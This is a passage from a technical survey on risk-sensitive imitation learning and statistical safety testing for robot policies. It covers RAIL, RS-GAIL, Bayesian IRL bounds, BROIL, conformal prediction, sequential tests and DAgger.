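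Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL) adds a penalty to GAIL's objective, equal to the 90% CVaR of a run's cost multiplied by a weight between 0.25 and 0.75. The learner doesn't know the expert's true cost function, so the penalty uses a cost from the *discriminator*, the network trained to distinguish the imitator from the expert. In effect, RAIL discourages the runs that look least like the expert's, which are not necessarily the most harmful.

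They then scored 50 runs of each policy using the simulator's true reward. The table gives each policy's average score in its worst 10% of runs. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

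RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks, and a better tail than the expert on three of them. However, the tail is the worst 10% of 50 runs, which is only five runs, so a single fall could change any of these numbers considerably. On Walker, GAIL's tail was better than the expert's, which doesn't fit the claim that imitators have heavier tails than experts.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and didn't find the poor tails. This didn't surprise them, because the simulated robots are deterministic and runs differ only through the policy's own randomness. They also point out that RAIL compares the imitator's tail with the expert's average, so it never takes the expert's own risk into account. Their alternative is to

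minimise E[C_π] subject to CVaR(C_π) ≤ CVaR(C_expert),

where C is the cost of a run. Because the expert's cost function is unknown, their algorithm, RS-GAIL, searches for a cost function that makes the imitator's mean and CVaR look as bad as possible next to the expert's, and trains the policy against it.

They prove that closely matching the expert's average loss doesn't ensure a similar tail of losses. In the worst case, the gap in CVaR is at least 1/(1−α) times the distance between the states and actions that the two policies visit. For example, if the expert never loses anything and the imitator loses 100 in 1% of runs, their mean losses differ by only 1, but their 95% CVaRs, the average losses over the worst 5% of runs, differ by 20.

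Lacotte and colleagues tested the algorithms on four simulated tasks with added randomness. On cart-pole, the average score in the worst 30% of runs was 294 for the expert, 208 for RS-GAIL, 163 for RAIL and 109 for GAIL. On the pendulum, however, all three imitators were much closer to a random policy than to the expert, and on Hopper and Walker the results for RS-GAIL and RAIL were within each other's margins of error. RS-GAIL's advantage became statistically significant when the researchers averaged only the ten best of the last 100 policies, which they chose separately for each measure. A user who doesn't know the true cost function couldn't make that choice. The researchers also gave every algorithm 100 expert runs, compared with between 1 and 20 in the original GAIL experiments, because only runs in the tail provide information about it.

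Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object that CVaR at one level captures only a small part of the expert's attitude to risk, so they try to match the expert's whole distribution of returns. If the learner's distribution is within a distance ε of the expert's, their means differ by at most ε and their CVaRs by at most ε/(1−α) at every level α.

Reproducing the expert's distribution of total reward requires a policy with memory. Suppose a bus driver loses either 0 or 1 minute at a traffic light, with equal probability. After a delay the driver takes a fast road that adds no time, and otherwise a slow road that adds a minute, so the bus always finishes exactly one minute behind its fastest possible time. An imitator that sees only the current junction can't take the delay into account, so it will be a minute early or late in half its runs, however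 it mixes the two roads. Lazzati and Metelli give the policy one extra input, the reward collected so far, and prove that this is enough to reproduce the expert's distribution. To keep the memory small, they round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most θ per step.

The method applies to problems with a finite table of states, and the main algorithms assume that the expert's reward is known. The version for an unknown reward also needs a model of the environment. Two methods for larger problems, *RAMAC* (2025) and *RS-Diffuser* (2026), combine CVaR with diffusion policies. *RS-Diffuser* did best overall on simulated robots that receive random penalties. But both methods learn from logs with a reward at every step, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

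### Ignorance of what the demonstrator values

Even in a world without chance, a robot may fail because it has misunderstood the task. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the full method behind their hospital-robot example. It starts with *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which assigns a probability to every reward function R in light of the demonstrations D:

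P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · ∏ exp(c·Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q_R(s, b)).

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of R before the robot has seen any demonstrations, and P(R | D) is the *posterior*. The product runs over the demonstrated states s and actions a, and the sum runs over the actions b available in each state. Q_R(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The number c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. If one action is better than another by 0.1, a demonstrator with c = 10 chooses it about 2.7 times as often, and one with c = 100 about 22,000 times as often. With c = 0, the actions are random and the demonstrations contain no information about R.

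The reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen, such as the type of terrain. Doubling every weight would double any shortfall without changing which policy is best, so Brown and Niekum fix the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. The bound then takes four steps:

1. Sample N reward functions from the posterior, using a random walk that visits each one in proportion to its probability.
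2. For each sampled reward function, calculate the policy's shortfall, which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the robot's policy.
3. Sort the N shortfalls from smallest to largest.
4. Return the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈Nα + z·√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up, and z depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. With N = 1,000, α = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the calculation is 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest shortfall. The simple estimate of the 95% VaR would be the 950th, and the extra 11 places allow for an unlucky sample. (The formula uses an approximation. An exact binomial calculation gives the 962nd.)

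The 95% confidence level covers only sampling error. With 100,000 samples, the formula selects the 95,113th, barely above the 95th percentile, so drawing more samples almost eliminates the allowance for that error. But it doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty about the demonstrator, which α reflects. At α = 0.95, reward functions with up to 5% of the posterior probability may imply a bigger shortfall than the VaR, and the demonstrator's true reward function could be among them even if the confidence level were raised to 99.9%.

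The calculation also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a random walk resemble each other. Brown and Niekum therefore kept only every twentieth sample in their workshop experiments.

A robot can ask for demonstrations until the bound falls below a tolerance. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this idea. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot asks for the demonstrations that it expects to lower its VaR. The method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the starting state for the next demonstration, either to reduce uncertainty about the reward or to improve the learned policy as much as possible.

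### Likely rewards against the worst case

An alternative is to assume the worst reward function. Let μ be a list of how often a policy encounters each feature, with later encounters discounted. The *worst-case feature-count bound* is the largest difference, for any single feature, between the expert's count and the robot's. If the expert's count for the right-hand lane is 3 and the robot's is 8, the bound is at least 5, because the expert might care only about staying out of that lane.

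Brown and Niekum compared the two bounds in a driving simulator. They computed each bound from a single 100-step demonstration, in which the car avoided collisions and otherwise changed lanes at random, and then used each bound to rank three policies. One policy drives safely but prefers the right-hand lane, one ignores other cars, and one tries to hit them.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound (rank) | 95% VaR bound (rank) |
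|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 (3rd) | 0.85 (1st) |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 (1st) | 1.09 (2nd) |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 (2nd) | 2.44 (3rd) |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver spends much more time in the right-hand lane than the demonstrator did, and collisions are too rare to produce an equally large difference in the counts. The VaR bound ranks the drivers correctly because it uses the demonstrator's choices. A driver who keeps avoiding other cars probably dislikes collisions, and the demonstrator's random lane changes suggest no strong preference for a lane.

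The VaR bound also needs far fewer demonstrations than earlier guarantees. Brown and Niekum compared it with Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2008 bound on 200 random grid worlds with eight types of terrain. The 95% VaR bound exceeded the true shortfall by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The older bound was off by 143 and 48, and in theory it would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what the VaR bound achieved with one. The VaR bound was at or above the true shortfall in 98% of cases.

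The comparison is a little unfair because the older bound is stronger. It holds for any reward function built from the features, while the VaR bound relies on the prior and on the model of how the demonstrator chooses. Much of the reduction in data comes from these extra assumptions. If they are roughly right, the VaR bound is probably the better choice for a hospital that can film ten demonstrations but not 23,000.

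### Choosing a policy with the tail in mind

Brown and Niekum's bound judges a policy that already exists. They also tried improving a policy by changing one action at a time to lower its VaR, but finding the policy with the lowest VaR is NP-hard. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, switch to CVaR, which is much easier to optimise. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that minimises

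λ · E[L] + (1−λ) · CVaR_α(L),

where L is the policy's loss under a reward function sampled from the posterior. With λ = 1, the robot cares only about the average over the reward functions, and with λ = 0 only about the worst 1−α share of them. The user sets λ.

The unknowns are the *occupancies*, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. The loss under any one reward function is a weighted sum of the occupancies, and the CVaR formula from the 100-run example adds one more main unknown, ν, so the problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

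Their first test uses a prior over costs and no demonstrations. A factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Neglect costs little on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaces parts in the two middle stages of wear and always does in the last. With intermediate values of λ, the factory could greatly reduce its tail risk for a small rise in average cost.

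In the second test, a demonstrator walks across a grid and avoids the red cells, which shows that red is worse than white but not by how much. The robot then starts from a corner that the demonstration never covered, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. With λ = 1, it takes the shortest way. With λ = 0, its choice depends on how Brown and colleagues define the loss. If L is the robot's loss compared with the demonstrator's, the robot avoids red completely. If L is the robot's own total loss, it crosses one red cell, because white cells may be penalised too and a long detour crosses many of them. Both policies minimise CVaR, so calling the robot "risk-averse" doesn't determine its path unless the baseline is also specified.

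BROIL had better average and tail performance than two earlier methods, one that assumes the worst reward and one that ignores risk. But the researchers measured performance on the same posterior that BROIL optimised against, so the test can't show whether that posterior was accurate.

### The policy-gradient version

A linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy and scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, so it collects no more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. It then adjusts the policy to do better on average, with extra weight on the reward functions under which the policy does worst.

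In one test, a simulated robot learns to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border. It learns only from three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Optimise the likeliest reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Optimise the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
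| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The better demonstrations happened to spend more time in the white area, so the most likely reward function included a small bonus for being there. Javed and colleagues think the policy trained on that function mostly idled there to collect the bonus. Many of the other plausible reward functions penalised the white area, so the PG-BROIL policy couldn't rely on idling and had to pick up rubbish. RAIL also uses CVaR, but it guards against unlucky runs under a single learned cost, not against that cost being wrong.

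In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The posterior contained no information about that region, but the average reward there happened to be slightly favourable. The policy trained on the average reward spent 13.5 steps per run in the region, compared with 1.7 for PG-BROIL, which also spent slightly longer at the target. Avoiding a region for lack of evidence is the opposite of the default in inverse constraint learning, which treats a place as allowed unless there is evidence against it. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed on average 23.9 more punches than it received, and no other method had a margin above 1.7.

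For the rubbish and boxing tasks, the researchers report results for the best λ they tried (0.8 for rubbish and 0.3 for boxing), but a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ this way. The methods that copy behaviour directly received only the better demonstration from each pair, so the fairest comparison is with the two methods that optimise a learned reward. Very cautious settings can also make the policy worse. In a navigation task, training with λ = 0 was unstable and produced a policy with a worse average and a worse tail than training with λ = 0.2.

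### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every bound in this family is computed from a posterior, which depends on choices made before the demonstrations began, most importantly the choice of features. The robot arm could avoid the unfamiliar region because its designers had included a feature that marked it. Without that feature, entering the region would not have affected the reward under any sampled reward function, so PG-BROIL's objective would not have favored avoiding it. Similarly, the features in the driving simulator's reward describe only lanes and collisions, so a policy that frightened cyclists could have a VaR of zero, even with a million samples and α = 0.999. Including a feature for everything that might matter leaves more reward functions possible, so a useful bound then requires more demonstrations.

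The prior matters less with many demonstrations, but the method is attractive because it works with few. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and call the choice of prior an open question. They also noticed that their model of the demonstrator tends to favour rewards spread along the route over a single reward at the end, even when both lead to the same behaviour. In their grid-world tests, they drew the true reward at random from the range of weights the prior covers and gave the robot the right features. The 98% success rate therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are nearly true.

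Brown and Niekum tested a wrong value of c. When the demonstrator chose at random 20% of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. With c = 50, the method treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bounds were often too low. This suggests setting c low when in doubt and accepting a looser bound. They also mention a technique that learns c from demonstrations of varying quality, but it used a large number of demonstrations.

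### A limit on the average shortfall

The shortfall in these bounds is a difference in *expected* returns, so for each reward function it averages over all the runs the policy might make. Suppose the reward in the corridor is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the robot is certain of this. A policy that hits the wall in 1% of runs has a shortfall of 0.01 compared with one that never does. A bound of 0.01 at α = 0.999 and 99.9% confidence would be correct, but at 200 trips a day the robot would still hit the wall about twice a day.

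The baseline can also hide harm. The shortfall compares the robot with the best possible policy, so if that policy drops one patient in 500, a robot that matches it has a shortfall of zero. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL "does not guarantee safety" and that financial systems sometimes crash despite using risk measures.

Brown and Niekum point out that any measure that depends on a policy and a reward function can replace the expected shortfall. An engineer who wants a stricter loss could therefore use the CVaR over runs for each reward function, then take the VaR over reward functions. For the robot from the start, with its six scratched walls and four broken arms, suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner values an arm at 1,000 instead of 100, and that the best policy loses nothing. The 95% VaR is then 40.6 for the average shortfall and 802 for the CVaR. The second figure is a better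 warning of how bad the worst runs would be, but it depends on only the worst five runs in 100, so the engineer needs many more runs to estimate it well.

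## How much can test runs show?

The number of runs an engineer needs depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out. Testing requires no access to the network's weights and no model of the demonstrator's preferences, so it works for policies too large to prove safe. However, the runs have to be independent and be done in the same conditions the robot will later work in.

### Runs without a failure

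If a policy fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The corridor policy that hits a wall once in 1,000 runs therefore has a 90% chance of completing 100 test runs without a collision.

To turn a clean record into a bound, the engineer finds the failure rate at which so much luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

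After n test runs without a failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. This bound is about 3% after 100 runs and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The corridor robot makes 200 trips a day, so 3,000 runs without a collision take 15 days and are still consistent with an average of one collision every five days. To show that it hits the wall at most once a year on average, the owner would need about 219,000 runs without a collision, which would take three years.

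If some runs fail, the *exact binomial bound* is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%.

Many papers use *Hoeffding's inequality* instead. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, it states that

Pr( |observed mean − true mean| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The factor of 2 covers errors in both directions, so an engineer who needs only an upper limit on failures can drop it. The table compares the two bounds at 95% confidence.

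| Clean runs | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 27.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for any distribution of scores, including those that vary the most. With 50 failures in 100 runs, it gives a bound of 62%, compared with 59% from the binomial formula. The gap is wider when the failure rate is near zero, and a Hoeffding bound of 0.1% would take about 1.5 million runs without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for scores such as the share of a task completed, where the binomial formula doesn't apply.

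### A worst-case design with a statistical check

The worst-case proof for the corridor needed a bound on the copying error at every point, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, keep the worst-case argument but check the error by sampling.

The expert is a predictive controller that makes a new plan at every step. In the example, computing a plan takes 0.71 seconds on average, while a network that imitates the controller takes 3 milliseconds.

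One approach starts by designing an expert controller that satisfies its constraints even if every action is off by up to a chosen tolerance η. The controller plans with a larger safety margin for states further in the future, because errors accumulate. Each plan must also end in a small *terminal set* around the target, where a simple controller is known to be safe. A theorem then guarantees that any policy whose actions stay within η of the expert's also satisfies the constraints.

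Next, a network learns to imitate the expert, and the researchers test it from randomly drawn starting states. The network controls the system, and at each step a program compares its action with the expert's. A run passes if the difference stays within η until the system reaches the terminal set. If a share μ̃ of p runs passes, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true chance of passing is at least

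μ̃ − √( ln(2/δ) / (2p) ).

If this is too low, they add more runs, and if it is still too low at a preset maximum, they retrain the network.

The method was tested on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The only action was the coolant flow, which could range from 0 to 2. The network trained on 1.6 million samples of the expert's actions. In the test, 99.87% of 34,980 runs stayed within the tolerance, η = 0.0051. With δ = 0.01, the formula subtracts 0.87 percentage points, so at least 99% of runs are safe, with 99% confidence. The procedure took roughly 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

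About 45 test runs exceeded the tolerance, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though they may have been safe anyway. The result allows up to 1% of starting states to lead to a violation, and because the simulation is deterministic, every run from one of those states would fail. The 1% limit applies to starting states drawn uniformly, so a reactor that often starts in a bad region could fail much more often. The example also assumes that the model of the reactor is exact.

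The method used more runs and computation than it needed. On the same runs, the exact binomial bound would have been about 99.8% instead of 99%. A simulator could also count constraint violations directly, without computing the expert's action at every step. The tolerance is still useful because it gives training a target and leaves the learned policy a margin for error.

The approach is harder to apply to larger problems. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) extended it to a real robot arm and reserved part of the tolerance for differences between the model and the arm. The network took 11 inputs, had about five million weights and was trained on about 50 million samples, but it met the error criterion at only about 90% of sampled points. A run passes only if every point on it meets the criterion, so the researchers couldn't give a high-probability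 guarantee for whole runs, although they saw no failures in their experiments.

### Conformal prediction

The methods above start with a limit and estimate how often runs exceed it. With *conformal prediction*, the engineer chooses the error rate and calculates the limit.

Suppose the corridor's owner wants a distance from the centre line that the next run will stay within with a probability of at least 80%. The calculation has three steps:

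1. Record some runs that played no part in training and give each a score, here its largest offset. Nine runs might score 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 21, 22, 26 and 31 cm.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − r)⌉, where n is the number of runs and r is the permitted error rate. With n = 9 and r = 0.2, k is 8.
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the limit, which is 26 cm.

If the next run comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It exceeds 26 cm only if it ranks 9th or 10th, which has a 20% chance. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the policy. A 95% limit requires at least 19 runs, and a 99% limit at least 99.

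The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine runs the engineer might have recorded. If the nine were unusually smooth, the limit will be too low. The chance that the limit covers less than 60% of future runs is about 7%. With 999 runs, the coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

The limit from conformal prediction is an estimate of the value at risk, so it too ignores the tail of the distribution, as Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* Some run-time failure detectors also use conformal prediction to set their alarm thresholds.

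### Small samples on real robots

Real trials are slow because somebody usually has to reset the scene after each one. Most studies report success rates from few trials, such as 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Even 40 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 7%.

Vincent and colleagues aim for the tightest possible lower bound on the success rate from few trials. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before applying the binomial formula. This removes the excess caution caused by counting successes in whole numbers, and no other valid lower bound is tighter on average. The drawback is that two laboratories with identical results can report slightly different bounds.

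One experiment tested a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table during training. With other objects present but none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%. A user who requires a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

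For scores that are not pass or fail, they bound the whole distribution by adding a fixed margin to the observed share of runs at or below each score. With 50 runs and 95% confidence, the standard formula for this margin gives 17 percentage points, and theirs is slightly smaller. That is too wide for a useful bound on the worst 5% of runs, which would take about 600 runs with the standard formula. Bounding only the 95% value at risk takes far fewer, because the largest loss in 59 runs is an upper bound on it with 95% confidence.

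Reporting practice still varies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that measuring a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 real trials. A team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 real and 200 simulated trials for each task, policy and condition, with evaluators who don't know which policy is running. RoboArena, which compares policies across seven institutions, has collected thousands of trials but reports no confidence intervals.

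### Deciding when to stop

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. A standard significance test requires them to fix the number of trials in advance. If they find no significant difference after 50 trials, then add 50 more and test again, they have two chances to mistake luck for a real difference.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets evaluators check the results after every trial. Evaluators set a maximum number of trials and an overall error limit, such as 5%, and divide that limit evenly among the possible stopping points. STEP then calculates in advance which combinations of successes are extreme enough to stop at each point.

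In a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP would have ended the comparison after 19 to 23 trials of each. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Octo and OpenVLA, two publicly available robot policies, put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. The STEP comparison was inconclusive, and the researchers estimate that a confident decision would take about 500 trials of each policy.

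A later test also uses partial credit for unfinished tasks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by

1 + ξ·(new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the pair is run. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. With ξ = 0.5, this takes eight clear wins in a row. On five real tasks, the method needed 286 trials, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 for a fixed plan.

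These tests show which policy is better, but not whether either is safe. OpenVLA failed to place the carrot in about a quarter of its trials. That failure rate would be unacceptable in many jobs, even if OpenVLA were proven better.

### Using simulation

Simulated runs are easy to collect in large numbers, but a simulator can be wrong. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some scenes both in simulation and in reality. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 further scenes, it succeeds 92% of the time in simulation and 80% of the time on the real robot. The simulator overestimates the success rate in those 50 scenes by 12 percentage points, and subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

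The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but it is narrower than one from real trials alone only if the simulator predicts individual results fairly well. In experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reduces the number of trials by choosing the most informative object positions and camera angles to test next. In a study with 2,331 real trials, this method typically needed at least 20 to 40% fewer trials than random testing. It is a good way to find weaknesses, but an engineer can't apply the binomial formula to trials selected this way, because they are not a random sample of the robot's work.

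*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses simulated tests during training. Its policies learn by trial and error instead of imitation, but the test works for any policy. Training starts with a small region of starting states that a simple controller can provably handle on a linear model. The program trains a policy there, then tests it on randomly drawn starts and disturbances. If a run breaks a constraint or performs worse than claimed, the program adds that case to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test from zero. Once a policy passes, the program enlarges the region.

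The safety criterion is a violation rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. By the zero-failure formula, showing this takes 459 runs without a violation. The final region was 6 times as large as the initial one for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. Four policies trained by standard reinforcement learning violated the constraints in 3 to 14% of cart-pole runs, even in the smaller initial region.

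The final policies also worked on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, including in the wind from a powerful fan. But passing the simulated test did not guarantee success elsewhere. Both quadrotor policies from the first stage had passed it for the small region, but neither could complete a course in a more realistic simulator.

### Retraining until the test is passed

Suppose an engineer tests a policy from 100 fixed starting positions, retrains it on the failures, and repeats this until all 100 runs succeed. The 3% bound no longer applies, because the policy may have learned to succeed from those 100 positions without improving from others.

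Testing every version on new runs solves this problem, but a policy can still pass by luck. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions that all fail in 3% of runs. Each has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 new runs without a failure, so there is a 62% chance that at least one does, and the engineer will deploy that version. Dividing the permitted error of 5% by the number of attempts corrects for this. With 20 attempts, each version must pass at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, which takes 197 runs without a failure instead of 99.

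Curcio and colleagues draw new runs after each retraining but mention no correction for the number of attempts. In the worst case, 50 attempts, each at 99% confidence, would have about a 40% chance of approving a policy that breaks the 1% limit. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness, and it also repeats the check as it adds runs. This hardly matters in the reactor example, where the policy exceeded the tolerance in 45 runs, because a policy that did so 1% of the time would have exceeded it in about 350.

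A *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") lets engineers use the same environments for training and for the guarantee, but this has a drawback. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, apply it to robots that must work in new environments, for example in an unfamiliar home or with an unfamiliar mug.

Training has two stages. In the first, a network learns to imitate several ways of doing a task, such as grasping a mug at different points on its rim. The network receives a random vector z along with its observations, and different values of z produce different behaviour. The initial distribution of z therefore defines a distribution over policies, called the prior P₀. The second stage freezes the network and adjusts the distribution of z by trial and error in N new training environments, producing a distribution P that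 favours the behaviours that work best.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

C_new(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

C_train is the average cost in the training environments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C_new is the expected cost in new ones. KL measures how far P has moved from the prior, P₀. The bound holds for every P at once, so the engineer may choose P after seeing the results, but the bound loosens as KL grows.

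For example, suppose the robot fails in 5% of runs across 500 training environments, with KL = 5 and δ = 0.01. The bound on its failure rate in new environments is 16.6%. With 5,000 environments it falls to 8.8%. With 500 environments and KL = 50, it rises to 29%. Good demonstrations help keep KL low because they leave the second stage less to change.

The bound applies to an average over environments and over random choices of z. A robot that fails every time in one home out of ten, and never in the others, satisfies a bound of 10%.

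### Where the test runs come from

All these methods assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the tests. If the corridor robot completes 3,000 runs on a dry floor without hitting the wall, its failure rate there is probably below 0.1%. But if one trip in 50 is on a mopped floor where it always hits the wall, its overall failure rate is at least 2%.

Test results also depend on where the runs start. A policy that makes a dangerous error only in a narrow band near the wall could pass any number of tests that start in the middle of the corridor, then crash when the robot starts near the wall.

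*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Suppose a robot picks up five randomly chosen mugs 20 times each without ever dropping them. That is strong evidence about those five mugs, but for mugs in general the sample size is five. The zero-failure bound is then 45%, so nearly half of all mugs could be ones that the robot always drops.

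Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. They warn against continuing until enough trials succeed, and against letting conditions change during the test, as the light does when the sun sets.

They also found it hard to predict which changes affect a policy's performance. In simulation, a policy that handled cans did much worse when they made the can lime green and the floor beige, but making the cube blue barely affected a policy that lifted a cube. They propose running new tests in each new setting, which requires the engineer to know what that setting will be.

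## How do small imitation errors grow?

Policy-induced shift can begin with one small steering error. Once the corridor robot is off the expert's path, its policy has no example to copy, and its next error may be larger. The damage from this shift depends on the length of the run, whether the actions come from a fixed list or a continuous range, and how the machine responds to a disturbance.

### From Tε to T²ε

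*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy's action differs from the expert's in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the policy's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states the expert would, so the chance that it makes a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, the sum of the chances at each step. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and it never recovers, so it incurs a loss of up to 1 on each of the T steps. Multiplying the chance of a mistake, Tε, by the maximum total loss, T, gives T²ε.

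With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later states, as with an image classifier, the expected cost would be only Tε = 0.1.

Some policies reach the bound. For example, a policy might take the wrong exit at the first step in 10% of runs and make no other mistakes in familiar states. Its error rate, averaged over 100 steps, is 0.001. Each wrong exit has a cost of 100, so the average extra cost is 10. If the same number of mistakes is spread evenly over the run, the extra cost is about 5, as it was for the driver stranded on the side strip.

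A better bound is possible when mistakes can be undone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. Here, ε is the error rate in the states that the *learned policy* visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof starts with a run by the expert alone, then lets the learned policy control one more step at a time before the expert takes over. Each of the T changes raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step.

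In the corridor, u is small because the expert halves any offset at the next step. Beside an open stairwell, one wrong action could ruin the whole run, so u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

### Asking the expert again

The second bound needs a low error rate in states that the learner reaches, and ordinary demonstrations don't cover those. *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, collects the missing data:

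1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In effect, the expert says whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have been (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The expert can also control the robot part of the time in early rounds, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never visit.

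After enough rounds, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on the data from all the rounds. If no available policy can copy the expert in those states, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear regression can meet that condition, but neural networks generally don't. The number of rounds in the proof grows at least in proportion to T, and with T² in the version for limited data.

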